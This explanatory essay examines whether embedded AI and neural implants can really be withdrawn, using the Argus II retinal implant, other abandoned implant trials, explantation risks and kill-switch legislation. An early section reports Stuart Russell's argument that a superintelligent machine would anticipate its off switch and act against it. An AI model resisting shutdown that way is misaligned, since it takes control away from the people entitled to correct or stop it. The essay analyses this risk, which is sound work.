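# How reversible embedded AI is once people and institutions depend on it

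## The claim that AI can be withdrawn, and what it assumes

An AI system is embedded when people have arranged their habits, their work or even their bodies around it, or when an institution has arranged its procedures around it. One example is a brain implant for Parkinson's disease whose software reads the activity of nearby nerve cells and adjusts the stimulating current by itself. The patient's doctor sets the drug doses to suit the implant, and the patient plans the day assuming it will work. A hospital might use a tool that marks suspicious scans, and its managers might take the tool into account when deciding how many radiologists to employ. A government agency might sort applications and draft replies with software that contains a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. The clerks may not know which model it is or which company supplies it,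 but their deadlines are now based on its speed.

The same language model is not embedded in this sense when someone just opens it in a browser tab for an occasional question, because nobody has changed anything to accommodate it.

Institutions and patients often adopt such systems on the understanding that they can withdraw any that disappoint or do harm. (Withdrawal here means ending the use of a system, whoever decides it and however they do it.) This makes adoption a fairly light decision, since a hospital can try the reading tool without knowing in advance whether it will work well there. How light the decision really is depends on what withdrawal involves, and the people who promise withdrawal have often meant something quite narrow by it.

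### "Just unplug it"

The best-known version of the claim is a reply to warnings about dangerous AI. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that "we can always just switch it off" was perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. The idea is as old as the field. Russell quotes Alan Turing on "turning off the power at strategic moments", though Turing had little faith in this remedy. The science presenter Bill Nye had more faith in it, and IEET's *Worrying about the Robo-pocalypse Is a First-World Problem* (2016) summarized his view that if we build robots that want to kill us, we can just unplug them.

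People in government also raise the idea that AI can be withdrawn. Officials at the British foreign ministry asked the question in the title of the essay *Can't we just unplug it?* when its author briefed them on the risks of AI. President Donald Trump said "We'll always have something to stop them" in a clip quoted in September 2026 by Raw Story's *'So striking': Trump's 'little robot' quip amid AI uproar alarms analyst*.

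Russell objects that a superintelligent machine would have already thought of the off switch and taken steps against it. It wouldn't need to fear death to do so, since a machine pursuing almost any objective will fail at it if somebody turns it off. His argument is about the machine's motives. *Can't we just unplug it?* sets motives aside and asks officials to think about mechanics, meaning whatever makes a system hard to shut down whether or not it resists, including people's dependence on it. Most of the trouble with embedded AI is mechanical in this sense. For example, a hospital may find it very hard to give up a scan-reading tool even though the tool doesn't resist.

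### The pig without its implant

Elon Musk made the same kind of claim about a brain implant. His company, Neuralink, develops an implant that picks up signals from brain cells through thin electrodes. At a livestreamed event in August 2020, its staff showed three pigs: one that had never had an implant, one that had carried hers for two months, and one, called Dorothy, whose implant the team had removed (Fortune, 2020).

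Musk presented Dorothy, a pig whose Neuralink implant had been removed, to settle worries about permanence. According to VentureBeat, he said a person might "decide you don't want it" or might want an upgrade, and would be well after the removal in either case. He described Dorothy as "healthy, happy, and indistinguishable from a normal pig". Musk called this the device's "reversibility", according to New Atlas' *Brain implants are going obsolete, like old phones. What happens next?*, but did not address the risks of taking it out. New Atlas cites a 2023 Reuters report that the US Food and Drug Administration had rejected Neuralink's application for a human trial, partly over questions about how surgeons could remove the device without damaging brain tissue. The agency later gave its approval.

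One healthy animal is weak evidence even about surgery. More importantly, Dorothy had never needed the device. It wasn't treating an illness, and she hadn't come to rely on it for anything she then had to do another way. By the definition above, the implant had been embedded only in her skull, not in the rest of her life. Removing an implant from a healthy pig can't show what happens to someone who has relied on one for years.

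### Five meanings of "reversible"

"Indistinguishable from a normal pig" is a high standard. Someone who calls a system reversible may be promising as much as that, or may mean only that it has an off switch. It helps to keep a separate word for each thing the promise could cover:

- Stopping: the system ceases to run, whatever remains in place.
- Removal: someone takes the system out of the body, product or workflow that holds it.
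- Substitution: another system takes over the same task.
- Reversion: people return to the way they worked or lived before the system.
- Restoration: people, skills and records are again as they would have been without the system.

Musk's remarks mixed several of these. The person who no longer wants the implant needs removal and reversion, the person who wants an upgrade needs substitution, and the description of Dorothy comes close to restoration.

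Restoration differs from the others because it compares people with how they *would have been* without the AI, which nobody can observe, rather than with how they were before. If a patient's disease advances during five years with an implant, the decline that would have happened anyway doesn't count against the device. This comparison can also make the standard harder to meet. A trainee who would have learned to read scans well unaided, but didn't, has lost something even though none of their skills got worse.

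Suppose the hospital has used its reading tool for those same five years and now decides against it. An administrator with the right password can stop it within a minute. Removal may take the technical staff another week, since other programs depend on its output. A rival product could take over the task after some months of contracts and testing. Reversion is harder, because two radiologists used to read every scan and the hospital has since let half of those posts lapse, so it would have to recruit. Full restoration is impossible at any price. The patient files contain five years of the tool's findings, doctors have relied on those findings in deciding whether to operate, and some of the younger radiologists have never worked without the tool.

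Demanding restoration of every technology would be unreasonable, because hardly anything people use for five years would meet that standard. But a hospital that signs the contract because the tool is "reversible" should know which of the five meanings of the word applies.

### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the reasoning from the off switch to easy adoption looks something like this:

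1. Someone has the means and the authority to stop the system.
2. Stopping the system ends its effects.
3. The people who relied on it can manage without it or with a replacement.
4. Stopping costs less than continuing, so the people who can stop the system will do so when they should.

Therefore an institution can treat deployment as a trial, and revise the decision later.

Few people who say "just unplug it" would spell out the argument this way, and the phrase itself covers little beyond the first assumption, but the argument needs all four. No one can stop a system without both the means and the authority to do so. If the system's effects outlast it, the harm continues after it is stopped. If people cannot manage without the system, stopping it causes harm too. And if the burden of stopping it is too great, the people in charge will leave it running.

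The technical case for saying that AI can be withdrawn is strongest where a single company runs the model on its own servers. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off is probably trivial to build: "You literally unplug a cable." He called a worldwide cut-off almost impossible. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, described a possible design for data centres in which every chip waits for a message from the authorities each minute and stops working if none arrives. Neither method would help much with a brain implant. After the Neuralink event, VentureBeat's columnist wanted to be able to have the chip removed at any hospital, and worried that only the company's own employees would know how to do it.

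Authority is less settled. In July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security step in when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend, Rozen (2026) reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*. On paper, then, the bill covers both halves of the premise. It was still in committee in mid-September, and in late November Lieu, by then the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed before the new Congress sat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries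 an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would pull the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The best evidence on this premise comes from the occasions in 2025 and 2026 when somebody forced an AI model out of use, and from experiments on corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by those entitled to order them.

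**The effects end when the system stops.** For some systems this premise is nearly true by definition. When a navigation app stops, it gives no more directions, and yesterday's directions no longer matter to anyone. The hospital's tool is different because people have acted on its output and filed it. The relevant evidence concerns residue, meaning the altered records, routines, decisions and copies that persist after a system stops. Implants allow a similar test in the body, since surgeons can report what happens to a patient when the current stops and when the hardware is removed.

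**Managing without AI.** Kim, Lee and colleagues argue in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared* that the danger lies in "AI Lock-In", a dependence so heavy that people lose skills and the capacity to function independently, which leaves them exposed when the AI becomes unavailable. They see it emerging in individuals, societies and whole nations. They argue largely from scenarios, which show how people could become unable to manage without AI more than how often this happens. Evidence of how often has to come from people who have actually lost a technology they relied on: implant patients whose device makers closed, professionals tested with the machine switched off, users of a discontinued chatbot, and offices that lost their AI model at short notice.

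**The losses from stopping.** Vermeer thought the local switch trivial but did not expect people to use it. "The incentives are just not aligned", he told Hall, because a shutdown harms competitiveness and operations. This premise depends on the previous one, since much of the loss falls on people who cannot manage without the system. It also leaves open whose losses count. A company can lose little by ending a service that its customers will miss badly, and a regulator can lose a lot by ending one that is harming people who have no say in the decision. Product recalls provide the longest record of such decisions, since makers and regulators have often had to judge whether taking back a faulty device does more harm than leaving it in place. An institution can reduce its own losses by keeping a fallback, a working alternative ready for the day the system stops.

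### What speaks for the claim

The claim still has some basis, because most software is replaceable and people replace it all the time. Firms roll back a bad update the same afternoon. When offices change their email provider, staff complain for a fortnight and then forget the old one. Companies replace AI models every few months, often without changing the interface, and many users never notice. The default expectation that a given program can be withdrawn without lasting damage will usually be right.

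There is also a good argument for trying AI tools in practice. A hospital can't know how a scan-reading tool will perform with its own scanners, patients and tired night staff until it uses the tool. If hospitals refused every tool until its safety was certain, they would never find out, and patients would go without the tools that help.

An invented example shows how much of a trial's value lies in being able to end it. Suppose a hospital thinks a tool is equally likely to save it 10 units of money a year or cost it 10 a year, for five years. If it must commit for all five years, it is equally likely to gain 50 or lose 50, so the expected gain is zero. If it can end a bad trial after one year free of charge, it loses only 10 in the bad case, and the expected gain rises to 20. But there may also be a stopping cost, the loss that falls on users and institutions when a system stops. With a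 stopping cost of 30, the hospital would still end a bad trial, for a total loss of 40, and the expected gain would fall to 5. With a stopping cost of 50, ending the trial would bring the total loss to 60, compared with 50 for continuing, so the hospital would keep a tool it knows is bad and the expected gain would again be zero.

The calculation treats the cost of stopping as constant. With embedded AI it probably rises, because people arrange more of their work around a system the longer they have it. Evidence of harm also takes time to gather, so by the time a hospital has enough of it to act, withdrawing the system may have become expensive. For some systems, the cost may stay low for years.

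The calculation also assumes that the hospital decides, pays and benefits. With an implant, those roles are split among a company, its investors, a surgeon and a patient. New Atlas reports that several makers of neural implants have gone bankrupt or dropped a product while their devices were still in people's bodies.

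## Neural implants whose makers stopped supporting them

When a maker stops supporting a neural implant, the device usually stays in the patient, who can keep using it as long as everything it depends on still works. These patients' experiences test the third premise, that people can manage without a system they relied on. Their implants are older and simpler than the self-adjusting Parkinson's implant described earlier, and contain little that would count as AI, but they depend on outside support in much the same way.

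### What an implant needs from outside the body

Second Sight Medical Products, a Californian company, made the Argus II, a retinal implant for blind people. The user wears sunglasses with a small video camera over the nose. The camera sends its picture to a video processing unit, a small computer on the user's belt, which reduces the picture to a pattern of 60 points. The unit sends the pattern back to the glasses, a transmitter beams it into the eye, and electrodes stimulate the retina, as the journalist Eliza Strickland explained in Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022). The user sees a crude image in black, white and grey. The implant also gets its power from the belt unit through the glasses, according to Cortigent, which now holds the technology. An undamaged implant therefore stops working if the glasses break.

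Someone also has to tune the device. AccessGUDID's *Argus ll Clinician Programming System*, an entry in a US government database, describes a laptop with dedicated software that connects to the belt unit and sets the electrical stimulation. The system is no longer in commercial distribution, so a clinic whose laptop fails can't simply order another. Users also need training to interpret the flashes of light, which don't look like ordinary sight.

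Other implants run on batteries, and replacing one can mean another operation. Somebody has to pay for that. During a trial it is often the sponsor, the company that funds the study, but insurers generally refuse to cover experimental treatments, and they may also refuse to maintain a device that regulators have only recently approved. Even routine obsolescence is expensive: replacing an outdated spinal cord stimulator costs around $40,000, according to an estimate that Saver and Saver (2026), in *Neural Implants*, cite. (One of them is a law professor and the other a neurologist.)

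Saver and Saver contrast neural implants with pacemakers. Most hospitals with a cardiology department can look after a pacemaker, but a neural implant may need specially trained people even to adjust its settings or change its battery. A patient can lose that support by moving house or changing insurer, or because the doctor who led the trial took a job at another hospital. Often the patient also needs the maker's permission to have the software altered, since patents, copyright and licences may forbid changes without it.

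Losing just one kind of support can make an implant useless to a patient. A patient with a working device, a good surgeon and generous insurance still gets no benefit if the device has drifted out of adjustment and nobody is legally allowed to recalibrate it.

### Argus II

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the Argus II on 13 February 2013, under an exemption for devices that treat rare conditions. FDA (2013) limited it to adults aged 25 or over with severe to profound retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic disease of the retina, who could see no more than bare light. The device was already on sale in Europe, where it had been approved in March 2011 and cost about $115,000. Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people, later agreed to pay about $150,000 for each device. More than 350 people received one.

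Some users of Second Sight's retinal implants benefited a lot from them. Terry Byland, who has an older Argus model in one eye and an Argus II in the other, told Science Friday that he could see the white stripes of a crosswalk and stay between them. For others, the implants did little or caused harm, including infections and detached retinas. One user reluctantly gave up the device after disappointing results, according to *How an investigation gave voice to people*, Strickland and Harris's (2022) account of their year-long investigation of Second Sight for the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

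Second Sight spent more than $300 million on visual prostheses over 24 years, but its Argus II implant brought in less than $32 million in seven years, according to Foundation Fighting Blindness (2022). In May 2019 the company decided to stop making the Argus II and concentrate on Orion, an implant that stimulates the visual part of the brain directly and so could help people with damaged eyes or optic nerves.

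That July the company wrote to Argus II users that their level of support would not change. It said that a full team of customer care and rehabilitation specialists would keep helping them and that it had secured future supplies. Eight months later, in March 2020, the company ran out of money. It laid off most of its staff and sold nearly everything it owned, including the laptops and shelves, without telling the users.

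Ross Doerr received his implant in 2019, the year production ended. Early in 2020 he learned he was eligible for software upgrades that might improve his vision. After hearing rumours about the company, he rang his vision therapist, who told him that the whole team had just lost their jobs and the upgrades weren't coming. Later his doctor wanted an MRI scan to check for a brain tumour, and Doerr couldn't find out whether the scan was safe with the implant in his eye. His dentist was nervous even about an X-ray. Patients can need the maker's help even after they give up on an implant, because any doctor who wants to scan or operate near it has to know how it will behave.

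Barbara Campbell was changing trains in the New York subway when her implant beeped and shut down, and it never worked again. Her story is perhaps the most striking in the investigation, but it is weaker evidence of abandonment than it may seem, because the device failed in 2013, six years before the phase-out. Second Sight's collapse matters more for people whose implants still worked, such as Byland, who told the reporters, "As long as nothing goes wrong, I'm fine." Nobody could ever repair the part inside the eye, and after 2019 nobody could supply a new one either.

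The investigation did some good before it was published. After learning that reporters were contacting its customers, Second Sight wrote to its American users and their doctors to say it had a limited stock of spare glasses and processing units, which it handed out case by case. It did not offer to repair or replace the implants themselves.

In August 2022, Second Sight merged with Nano Precision Medical, which was developing drug-releasing implants. The combined company, Vivani, put the vision business into a subsidiary, Cortigent. By then, some Argus II users had assembled working systems from leftover parts, some had vowed to keep using the device as long as possible, and a few had had it removed, StatNano (2023) reported. More job cuts followed in October 2023. By December 2024 Cortigent had seven employees, and it has acknowledged that the 2020 layoffs made it harder to support users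 and clinics, according to MedTech Dive.

The latest change came in August 2026, when Vivani agreed to merge Cortigent into ClearOne, which had sold its conferencing equipment business and ended 2025 with $220,000 in unrestricted cash. Koff (2026), in *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home*, reports that both companies' accounts carried warnings of substantial doubt about whether they could stay in business. They plan to raise $10 million to $15 million, which Koff expects to pay for early work on Orion and preparation for a trial, but probably not the whole trial. There would probably be little left for a product that earns nothing.

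It is unclear how many people still see with an Argus II. Harris said in 2022 that he and Strickland didn't know how many still had the device. Cortigent says, without giving a number, that "many" have used theirs for more than ten years, and presents this as proof of good manufacturing. The reporters found nearly a dozen users, starting from the positive news stories that had followed many of the operations, so their sample probably leans towards people who did well at first. They also asked the FDA for a long-term study of 30 recipients, and were still waiting when they wrote. Their reporting shows that a company can leave its patients without help, and how that happens, but not what share of the 350 were harmed.

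### Losing the software, or the money

Second Sight's users ran short of parts and people, while Autonomic Technologies' patients lacked access to software. The company made an implanted stimulator for cluster headache, which causes repeated attacks of severe pain on one side of the head, and halted its clinical trials in 2019. More than 700 people who had used the device wanted to continue, Saver and Saver write. Their stimulators needed periodic recalibration with the company's proprietary software, which the company refused to let them adjust.

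Saver and Saver explain that a struggling firm may guard software it has stopped using because intellectual property is one of the few things it can still sell or offer its creditors, and it is worth more without obligations attached. In this case the sale also helped the patients. Another company bought Autonomic's intellectual property, the FDA granted a "breakthrough device" designation, and the participants could then get the software, according to Saver and Saver. The designation speeds up a device's development and review but doesn't approve it for sale, so the new owner's willingness to provide the software probably mattered more. The 700 therefore depended on somebody seeing commercial value in their device. Saver and Saver don't report how many still had a usable stimulator when access reopened, or how the participants coped in the meantime.

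The BROADEN trial went wrong more gradually, and its sponsor was not in financial danger. St. Jude Medical, which Abbott Laboratories later bought, was testing brain electrodes as a treatment for severe depression. It stopped the study when a review at six months found that patients receiving active stimulation had not improved by a statistically significant amount compared with a control group. But 44 participants believed the device was helping them and asked to keep it.

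The company had agreed at the outset to pay either for surgical removal or, for those who kept the device, for rechargeable batteries. It had not agreed to pay for maintenance or further operations, which some participants couldn't afford. Saver and Saver, who don't follow the 44 any further, conclude that without this money, those participants could not in practice make effective use of devices they had come to depend on.

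These patients had come to depend on the device whether or not it helped them, and the trial result leaves doubt about what they stood to lose. Depression gets better and worse on its own, and people who have agreed to brain surgery have strong reasons to hope it worked. But an average that shows no clear effect is compatible with a large benefit for a few people. The company had good grounds for not developing the device further, though some of the 44 patients may still have been right that it helped them.

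Sometimes companies and doctors find a way to continue support. NeuroPace, a small company with an epilepsy implant, got into financial difficulty and looked for others to help support its trial participants afterwards. Academic hospitals and insurers wouldn't pay. In the end, NeuroPace donated the device and doctors treated the uninsured participants for free. This was generous, but patients can't count on such an arrangement before surgery.

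### What counts as abandonment

People who write about these cases call them abandonment, but until recently the word had no agreed meaning for implants. In medicine, it usually means that a doctor stops treating a patient who still needs care, without proper notice or help finding another doctor. That definition fits poorly when a manufacturer stops supporting an implant.

Okun, Marjenin and colleagues proposed a standard definition in *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment* (April 2024). The work began with a September 2023 meeting on neural interfaces at the Royal Society. They searched the medical database PubMed with phrases such as "abandonment and deep brain stimulation" and found 734 articles, of which only seven dealt with the problem. A group of eleven then agreed on a definition through discussion, drawing on those articles, other literature and their own experience.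 The group included ethicists, engineers, doctors, a regulatory specialist and two people with implants.

Their general description is a failure to support the medical needs of patients who, through no fault of their own, lack the medical, technical or financial means to keep an implant safe and effective. More exactly, they count any one of the following as abandonment:

1. The people seeking a patient's consent fail to explain what plans exist for medical, technical and financial support during and after a trial, or that there are none.
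2. Those responsible fail to give reasonable support before the end of the device's labelled lifetime.
3. They fail to deal with an immediate need, such as an infection or a device that needs reprogramming, and this could make the device unsafe or less effective.
4. A trial fails, the consent process did not cover continued access to the device, and the organizers make no reasonable effort to arrange access and support for the patients who benefit.

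The last item is deliberately narrow. Okun and colleagues stress that a failed trial is not in itself abandonment, since stopping a device that is unsafe or doesn't work is responsible. But they expect the organizers to warn participants beforehand that this might happen, tell them when it does, and direct them to other accepted treatments.

Two of the three cases fit the definition fairly easily. Second Sight left Doerr without an answer about an urgent scan, and Autonomic withheld the software its patients needed for reprogramming. BROADEN is harder to classify because its sponsor had settled in advance what it would pay for and offered removal or batteries, so the clause on failed trials may not apply. Whether the company owed "reasonable" support for the rest of the device's labelled lifetime depends on what is reasonable for a treatment that failed its trial, which the definition doesn't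 specify. A maker could also reduce its duty somewhat by printing a shorter lifetime on the label.

Okun and colleagues admit that the literature was thin and that they may have missed things. Their definition relies much more on the group's judgment than on the search, because 727 of the 734 articles were irrelevant or duplicates. It is still useful because it covers lost support as well as lost hardware, and doesn't require bad intent.

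### Why the law seldom helps

A definition in a medical journal doesn't give anyone a right to sue. Saver and Saver review the claims a patient could bring in American courts and expect most of them to fail.

Patients can validly agree to have no support for their implants after a trial. Once a doctor has disclosed a risk and the patient has accepted it, the doctor has generally met the duty of informed consent, even if the risk comes true. But patients may not take in what they agreed to. In one study that Saver and Saver cite, just days or weeks after the consent conversation, about a third of participants with neural implants couldn't remember any discussion of access after the trial. Even then, a signed form can protect the company and the doctors.

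An ordinary malpractice claim is also difficult, because the patient normally has to show that the doctor departed from professional custom, and the custom with neural implants has been to offer little support once a trial is over. The patient must then prove an injury, usually a physical one. That is hard for someone who has lost a sense of independence or feels like a different person without the device, especially if the trial data suggest that the device never worked. Doctors have a legal duty not to abandon patients, but they can usually meet it by giving notice and time to find another doctor, and it isn't clear that the duty applies to researchers.

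Contract claims look more likely to succeed, because sponsors and researchers sometimes do make promises. Two lawsuits against the drug company Amgen show how such claims tend to turn out. Amgen had been testing a Parkinson's drug delivered through tubes into the brain. It ended the trials after disappointing results and declined to keep supplying the drug, even though the FDA had said it could do so for certain individuals. Several participants sued. Their consent form had said they could choose to continue for another 24 months, and they said one of the researchers had promised them the drug if it was at all effective.

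The participants lost. The courts reasoned that the consent form was an agreement between the participants and the researchers. Amgen had a separate contract with the researchers and universities, so it had promised the participants nothing. The participants also argued that Amgen owed them a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put their interests first. The courts rejected this because the company had kept its distance from them, as a sponsor should if it wants a sound trial. This reasoning is a problem for implant patients, because the promises they receive usually come from someone other than the party that controls the device.

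Second Sight sent its July 2019 letter directly to users, so a court might take it more seriously than what a researcher said on Amgen's behalf. But most users already had the implant by then, so they would have to show that believing the letter led them to do something that harmed them. If they won, they would still probably recover little, because the company has sold even its shelves.

American research rules add little. Researchers must tell participants how long a study should last and under what circumstances they might be removed from it. The rules don't expressly require researchers to explain that a sponsor might pull out for commercial reasons, which is probably the possibility participants are least likely to think of. An ethics board must approve each trial in advance and can ask for a plan for what happens afterward, but its main sanction is withdrawing approval, which has no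 effect once the trial has finished. The FDA has no clear obligation to consider that support might end when it judges whether a device is safe and effective.

Professional ethics goes further than the law. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, requires sponsors and researchers to make provisions in advance for participants who still need a treatment that the trial has found beneficial. It doesn't specify how beneficial the treatment has to be, how long the provisions should last, or who should pay, and the BROADEN participants would have needed to know all three.

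### Are neural implants a special case?

Saver and Saver resist the idea of stricter rules for neural implants. They think much of the argument for such rules rests on "neuroexceptionalism", the belief that technology for the brain needs special safeguards because the brain is special.

Saver and Saver mainly reply that other patients are in much the same position, and that the differences are mostly ones of degree. People with heart implants may need them to walk and feed themselves, and people with artificial limbs or reconstructed breasts may regard these as part of their body. Losing a treatment can also be terrible when it doesn't stay in the body. One of the Amgen participants said the drug "gave me back my life", and another described stiffness and constant pain after stopping it. Cancer patients who join trials as a last resort are vulnerable in the same way as people with neural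 implants.

To show that drugs can leave permanent effects, they cite a population study in which people who took benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, for more than three months were more likely to be diagnosed with Alzheimer's later. But the sedatives may not be the cause, because doctors prescribe them for anxiety and poor sleep, which can both be early signs of dementia. The Amgen comparison is much stronger, because the patients' accounts closely resemble those of people who lost an implant.

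Another worry is that heavy duties to trial participants could reduce the supply of devices. If sponsors had to support every participant for life, trials would become more expensive, and companies might invest in something else. A firm might also feel tied to its first design when it should move to a better one. Future patients would lose out without knowing it. Money for trial participants might also come at the expense of people with the same illness who never got into the trial. Some participants in an interview study thought it fair to bear part of the cost themselves, since the researchers had told them in advance that support would end.

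The worry about cost seems serious, given Second Sight's accounts. If supporting one Argus II user cost $5,000 a year (an invented figure), supporting 350 of them for 20 years would cost $35 million, more than the product ever earned. A company that foresaw this bill might never have made the Argus II, and Byland would not have had its help at crosswalks. But users still need support even if the company has no duty to pay for it. They then mostly go without, and they are less able than the company to foresee that loss or insure against it.

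Saver and Saver's argument works well against singling out the brain, but it supports less convincingly the idea that neural implant patients are no more exposed to losing support than others. Their own contrast with pacemakers suggests that these patients are more exposed. A pacemaker patient whose hospital closes can go to another one, while an Argus II user needs parts from a single supplier and clinicians who know a device that only 350 people ever received. Argus II users are so exposed because few people and firms can support the device, which could be equally true of a rare heart device or specialized software.

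The two of them call it "especially unreasonable and even cruel" to leave volunteers with an unsupported device because of a company's poor business planning. They propose that sponsors set money aside before a trial begins. The rule would apply to every technology that carries this risk, neural or not, and the money could pay for a standard treatment if keeping the device working isn't feasible.

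## Removing an implant: surgical risk, rebound symptoms and loss of self

Surgeons can remove most neural implants, so patients don't always have to keep a device whose maker no longer supports it. This surgery, called explantation, is the most literal test of reversibility because it shows whether the device's effects end once it is gone and how patients manage without it.

### What the surgeon has to undo

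How hard an implant is to remove depends largely on what holds it in place. EyeNet Magazine's *Retinal Implants for RP* (2019) describes how surgeons put in the Argus II, the retinal implant whose users Second Sight abandoned. The surgeon wraps a silicone band carrying an antenna and a sealed case of electronics around the eyeball and stitches it to the white of the eye. The surgeon then takes out the gel that fills the eye, passes the electrode array in through a small cut, and tacks it to the retina. To remove everything, a surgeon would have to reopen the eye, release the tack, draw out the array and free the band.

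Scar tissue can make removal harder. EyeNet Magazine cites a study of 20 eyes, half of which developed scar-like tissue between the array and the retina. In most patients this progressed to a splitting of the retina's layers, although their vision didn't change. Pulling on an array that had stuck to the retina could presumably tear the retina. Argus II users have little natural sight to lose, but the surgeon takes out the eye's own lens during implantation, and removing the device won't bring it back.

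A deep brain stimulator has thin leads that run through the skull to electrodes deep in the brain, an extension wire under the skin, and a pulse generator, usually in the chest, that holds the battery. Surgeons can remove some of these parts and leave the others. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 publications on removing neural devices, 67 of which gave infection as a reason. If the infection is superficial, some teams try antibiotics first. One team also considers how much the patient depends on the stimulator.

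Surgeons who have to remove an infected system may leave part of it in place. Malinova, Jaskólski and colleagues (2021), in *Frameless x-ray-based lead re-implantation after partial hardware removal*, describe removing everything except the section of electrode inside the brain, which preserves the path for a new one. Pieces can also be left behind by accident when a lead breaks. *Removal of sacral neuromodulation quadripolar tined-lead using a straight stylet* cites a 7.5% breakage rate for leads that stimulate nerves at the base of the spine. Small barbs anchor those leads, so the figure probably doesn't apply to smooth brain leads.

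Other electrodes sit on the surface of the brain, and the surgeon has to reopen the skull to remove them. The seizure-warning implant made by NeuroVista, a Seattle company, used a cross-shaped silicone strip of this kind. Removing it should be gentler than withdrawing electrodes that pierce the tissue, as Neuralink's do, but even a surface strip disturbs the brain. The first recordings from NeuroVista's patients were so strange that the researchers almost gave up the trial before they realized that the brain was reacting to the surgery. The reaction took a couple of months to settle. A similar reaction after removal would go unrecorded because the electrodes would be gone.

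### Rates, risks and prices

Surgeons remove roughly one in twenty deep brain stimulators, based on the 5.6% rate that Murin, Prabhune and Martins (2025) cite in *Optimizing Multivariable Logistic Regression for Identifying Perioperative Risk Factors*. They also cite a rate of 4.4% for removals and revisions combined. The combined rate should be the higher of the two, so the figures must come from different patients or use different definitions. In their own data from a Californian hospital, 5 of 38 patients (13%) had the stimulator removed, but with so few patients, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 28%.

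Removal is much more common with spinal cord stimulators, which treat chronic pain. *Risk Factors Associated with Spinal Cord Stimulation Failure* reports 25 removals among 108 patients, and *Sustainability of Pain Reduction from Trial Stimulation to Long-Term Follow-Up* reports 44 among 155, after six years on average. In both, the most common reason was poor pain relief.

Few patients die from operations to revise or remove a deep brain stimulator. Spanish hospitals recorded 497 admissions for these operations between 2002 and 2019, and three patients died in hospital, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation for Movement Disorders in Spain*. Bleeding and infection are more common. Of the 132 patients in *Postoperative lead migration in deep brain stimulation surgery*, nine had bleeding inside the skull, five of them with symptoms, and 15 had deep infections that needed surgery. These were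 complications of implantation, though, so they matter most to someone who has a stimulator removed and later wants another.

The removal rates are hard to compare because doctors use the word "explantation" loosely. Only three of the 100 publications that Vooijs and colleagues reviewed define it explicitly, and in 44 it didn't always mean permanent removal and might refer to replacing a battery or reinstalling the system. Patients who do well with a device seldom ask to have it removed, so most of these operations are poor evidence about the effects of losing a device that helps.

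Prices are also easy to misread. The often-quoted $40,000 for replacing an outdated spinal cord stimulator covers both the surgery and the new device, according to New Atlas, which cites a 2022 article in *Nature*. It is not the price of removal alone. In Vooijs and colleagues' review, a similar figure, $42,140, was the median cost of treating patients whose spinal stimulators had been removed, compared with $27,822 for patients who kept theirs. Some of that gap probably reflects how ill the first group was.

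The same review cites one study in which removing a deep brain stimulator cost an average of $12,729, while Murin and colleagues cite more than $22,000. In another study in the review, removing the pulse generator cost €29,301 and procedures to save the device cost €9,499, which gives hospitals a financial reason to try saving it.

Most people who take part in implant trials end up with a deactivated implant still in their body, according to *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access to Maintenance* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026). Leaving it in place avoids surgery but can restrict their medical care. An implant makes an MRI scan difficult without special equipment, and a deep brain stimulator can exclude its owner from later trials of other treatments. Five of the 25 spinal removals in the first series above took place partly or wholly because the patient needed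 an MRI. Removal doesn't always solve this problem, since a broken piece of the lead left in the body can heat up in the scanner.

### When the symptoms come back

Stopping a stimulator takes no surgery, but for some patients it is the dangerous part of removal. Deep brain stimulation controls symptoms without repairing their cause. Foulkes and colleagues quote a trial participant who had it for depression: "If this turns off, I get sick again." Sometimes the symptoms return worse than they were before the implant, which doctors call rebound.

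Much of the evidence on rebound comes from people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Foulkes and colleagues rely on two studies of such patients. Vora and colleagues (2012) reported on people in an American research cohort whose stimulator batteries had run down, and Ooms and colleagues (2014) described the mood symptoms that followed when stimulation stopped abruptly. Foulkes and colleagues conclude from these and a later study of tremor that symptoms return and are "at times" worse than before stimulation.

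If a doctor switches off the current and the patient knows it, dread may account for some of the decline. Expectation is a less likely explanation when a flat battery takes the patient by surprise, but it may then be unclear when the current stopped. Stimulation for this disorder is also rare, and the FDA allows it only under the kind of exemption it gave the Argus II. Studies like these are much better evidence that rebound happens than of how often it happens.

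It matters why a patient ends up worse than before the implant. The illness may have advanced during the years of stimulation, which doesn't count against the device. The doctor may have reduced the patient's drugs because the implant was working, so that the patient now has neither treatment at full strength. Or the brain may have adapted to the current and now function worse without it. Only in the last case has the device itself left the patient's brain worse off than if they had never had it, and a before-and-after comparison can't tell the three causes apart.

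The most severe cases involve people with Parkinson's disease who could not manage without their stimulators. Vooijs and colleagues found reports of a few patients who went into crisis after surgeons removed the devices. Their bodies lost control of functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and some came close to death in intensive care. Two other patients had such a crisis because they couldn't afford an emergency replacement.

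Surgeons can sometimes prevent this by making a permanent change before they remove the device. *Lesioning Through a Directional Deep Brain Stimulation Lead in the Subthalamic Nucleus* (Martinez Nunez, Kusyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a 59-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator was working extremely well when the wound opened and became infected. She was worried about losing the stimulator. Her surgeons connected the lead in her brain to a radiofrequency machine, used it to destroy a small part of the region the lead had been stimulating, and then removed the whole system. The lesion was meant to replace the stimulation, but it can't be turned down or switched off as a stimulator can.

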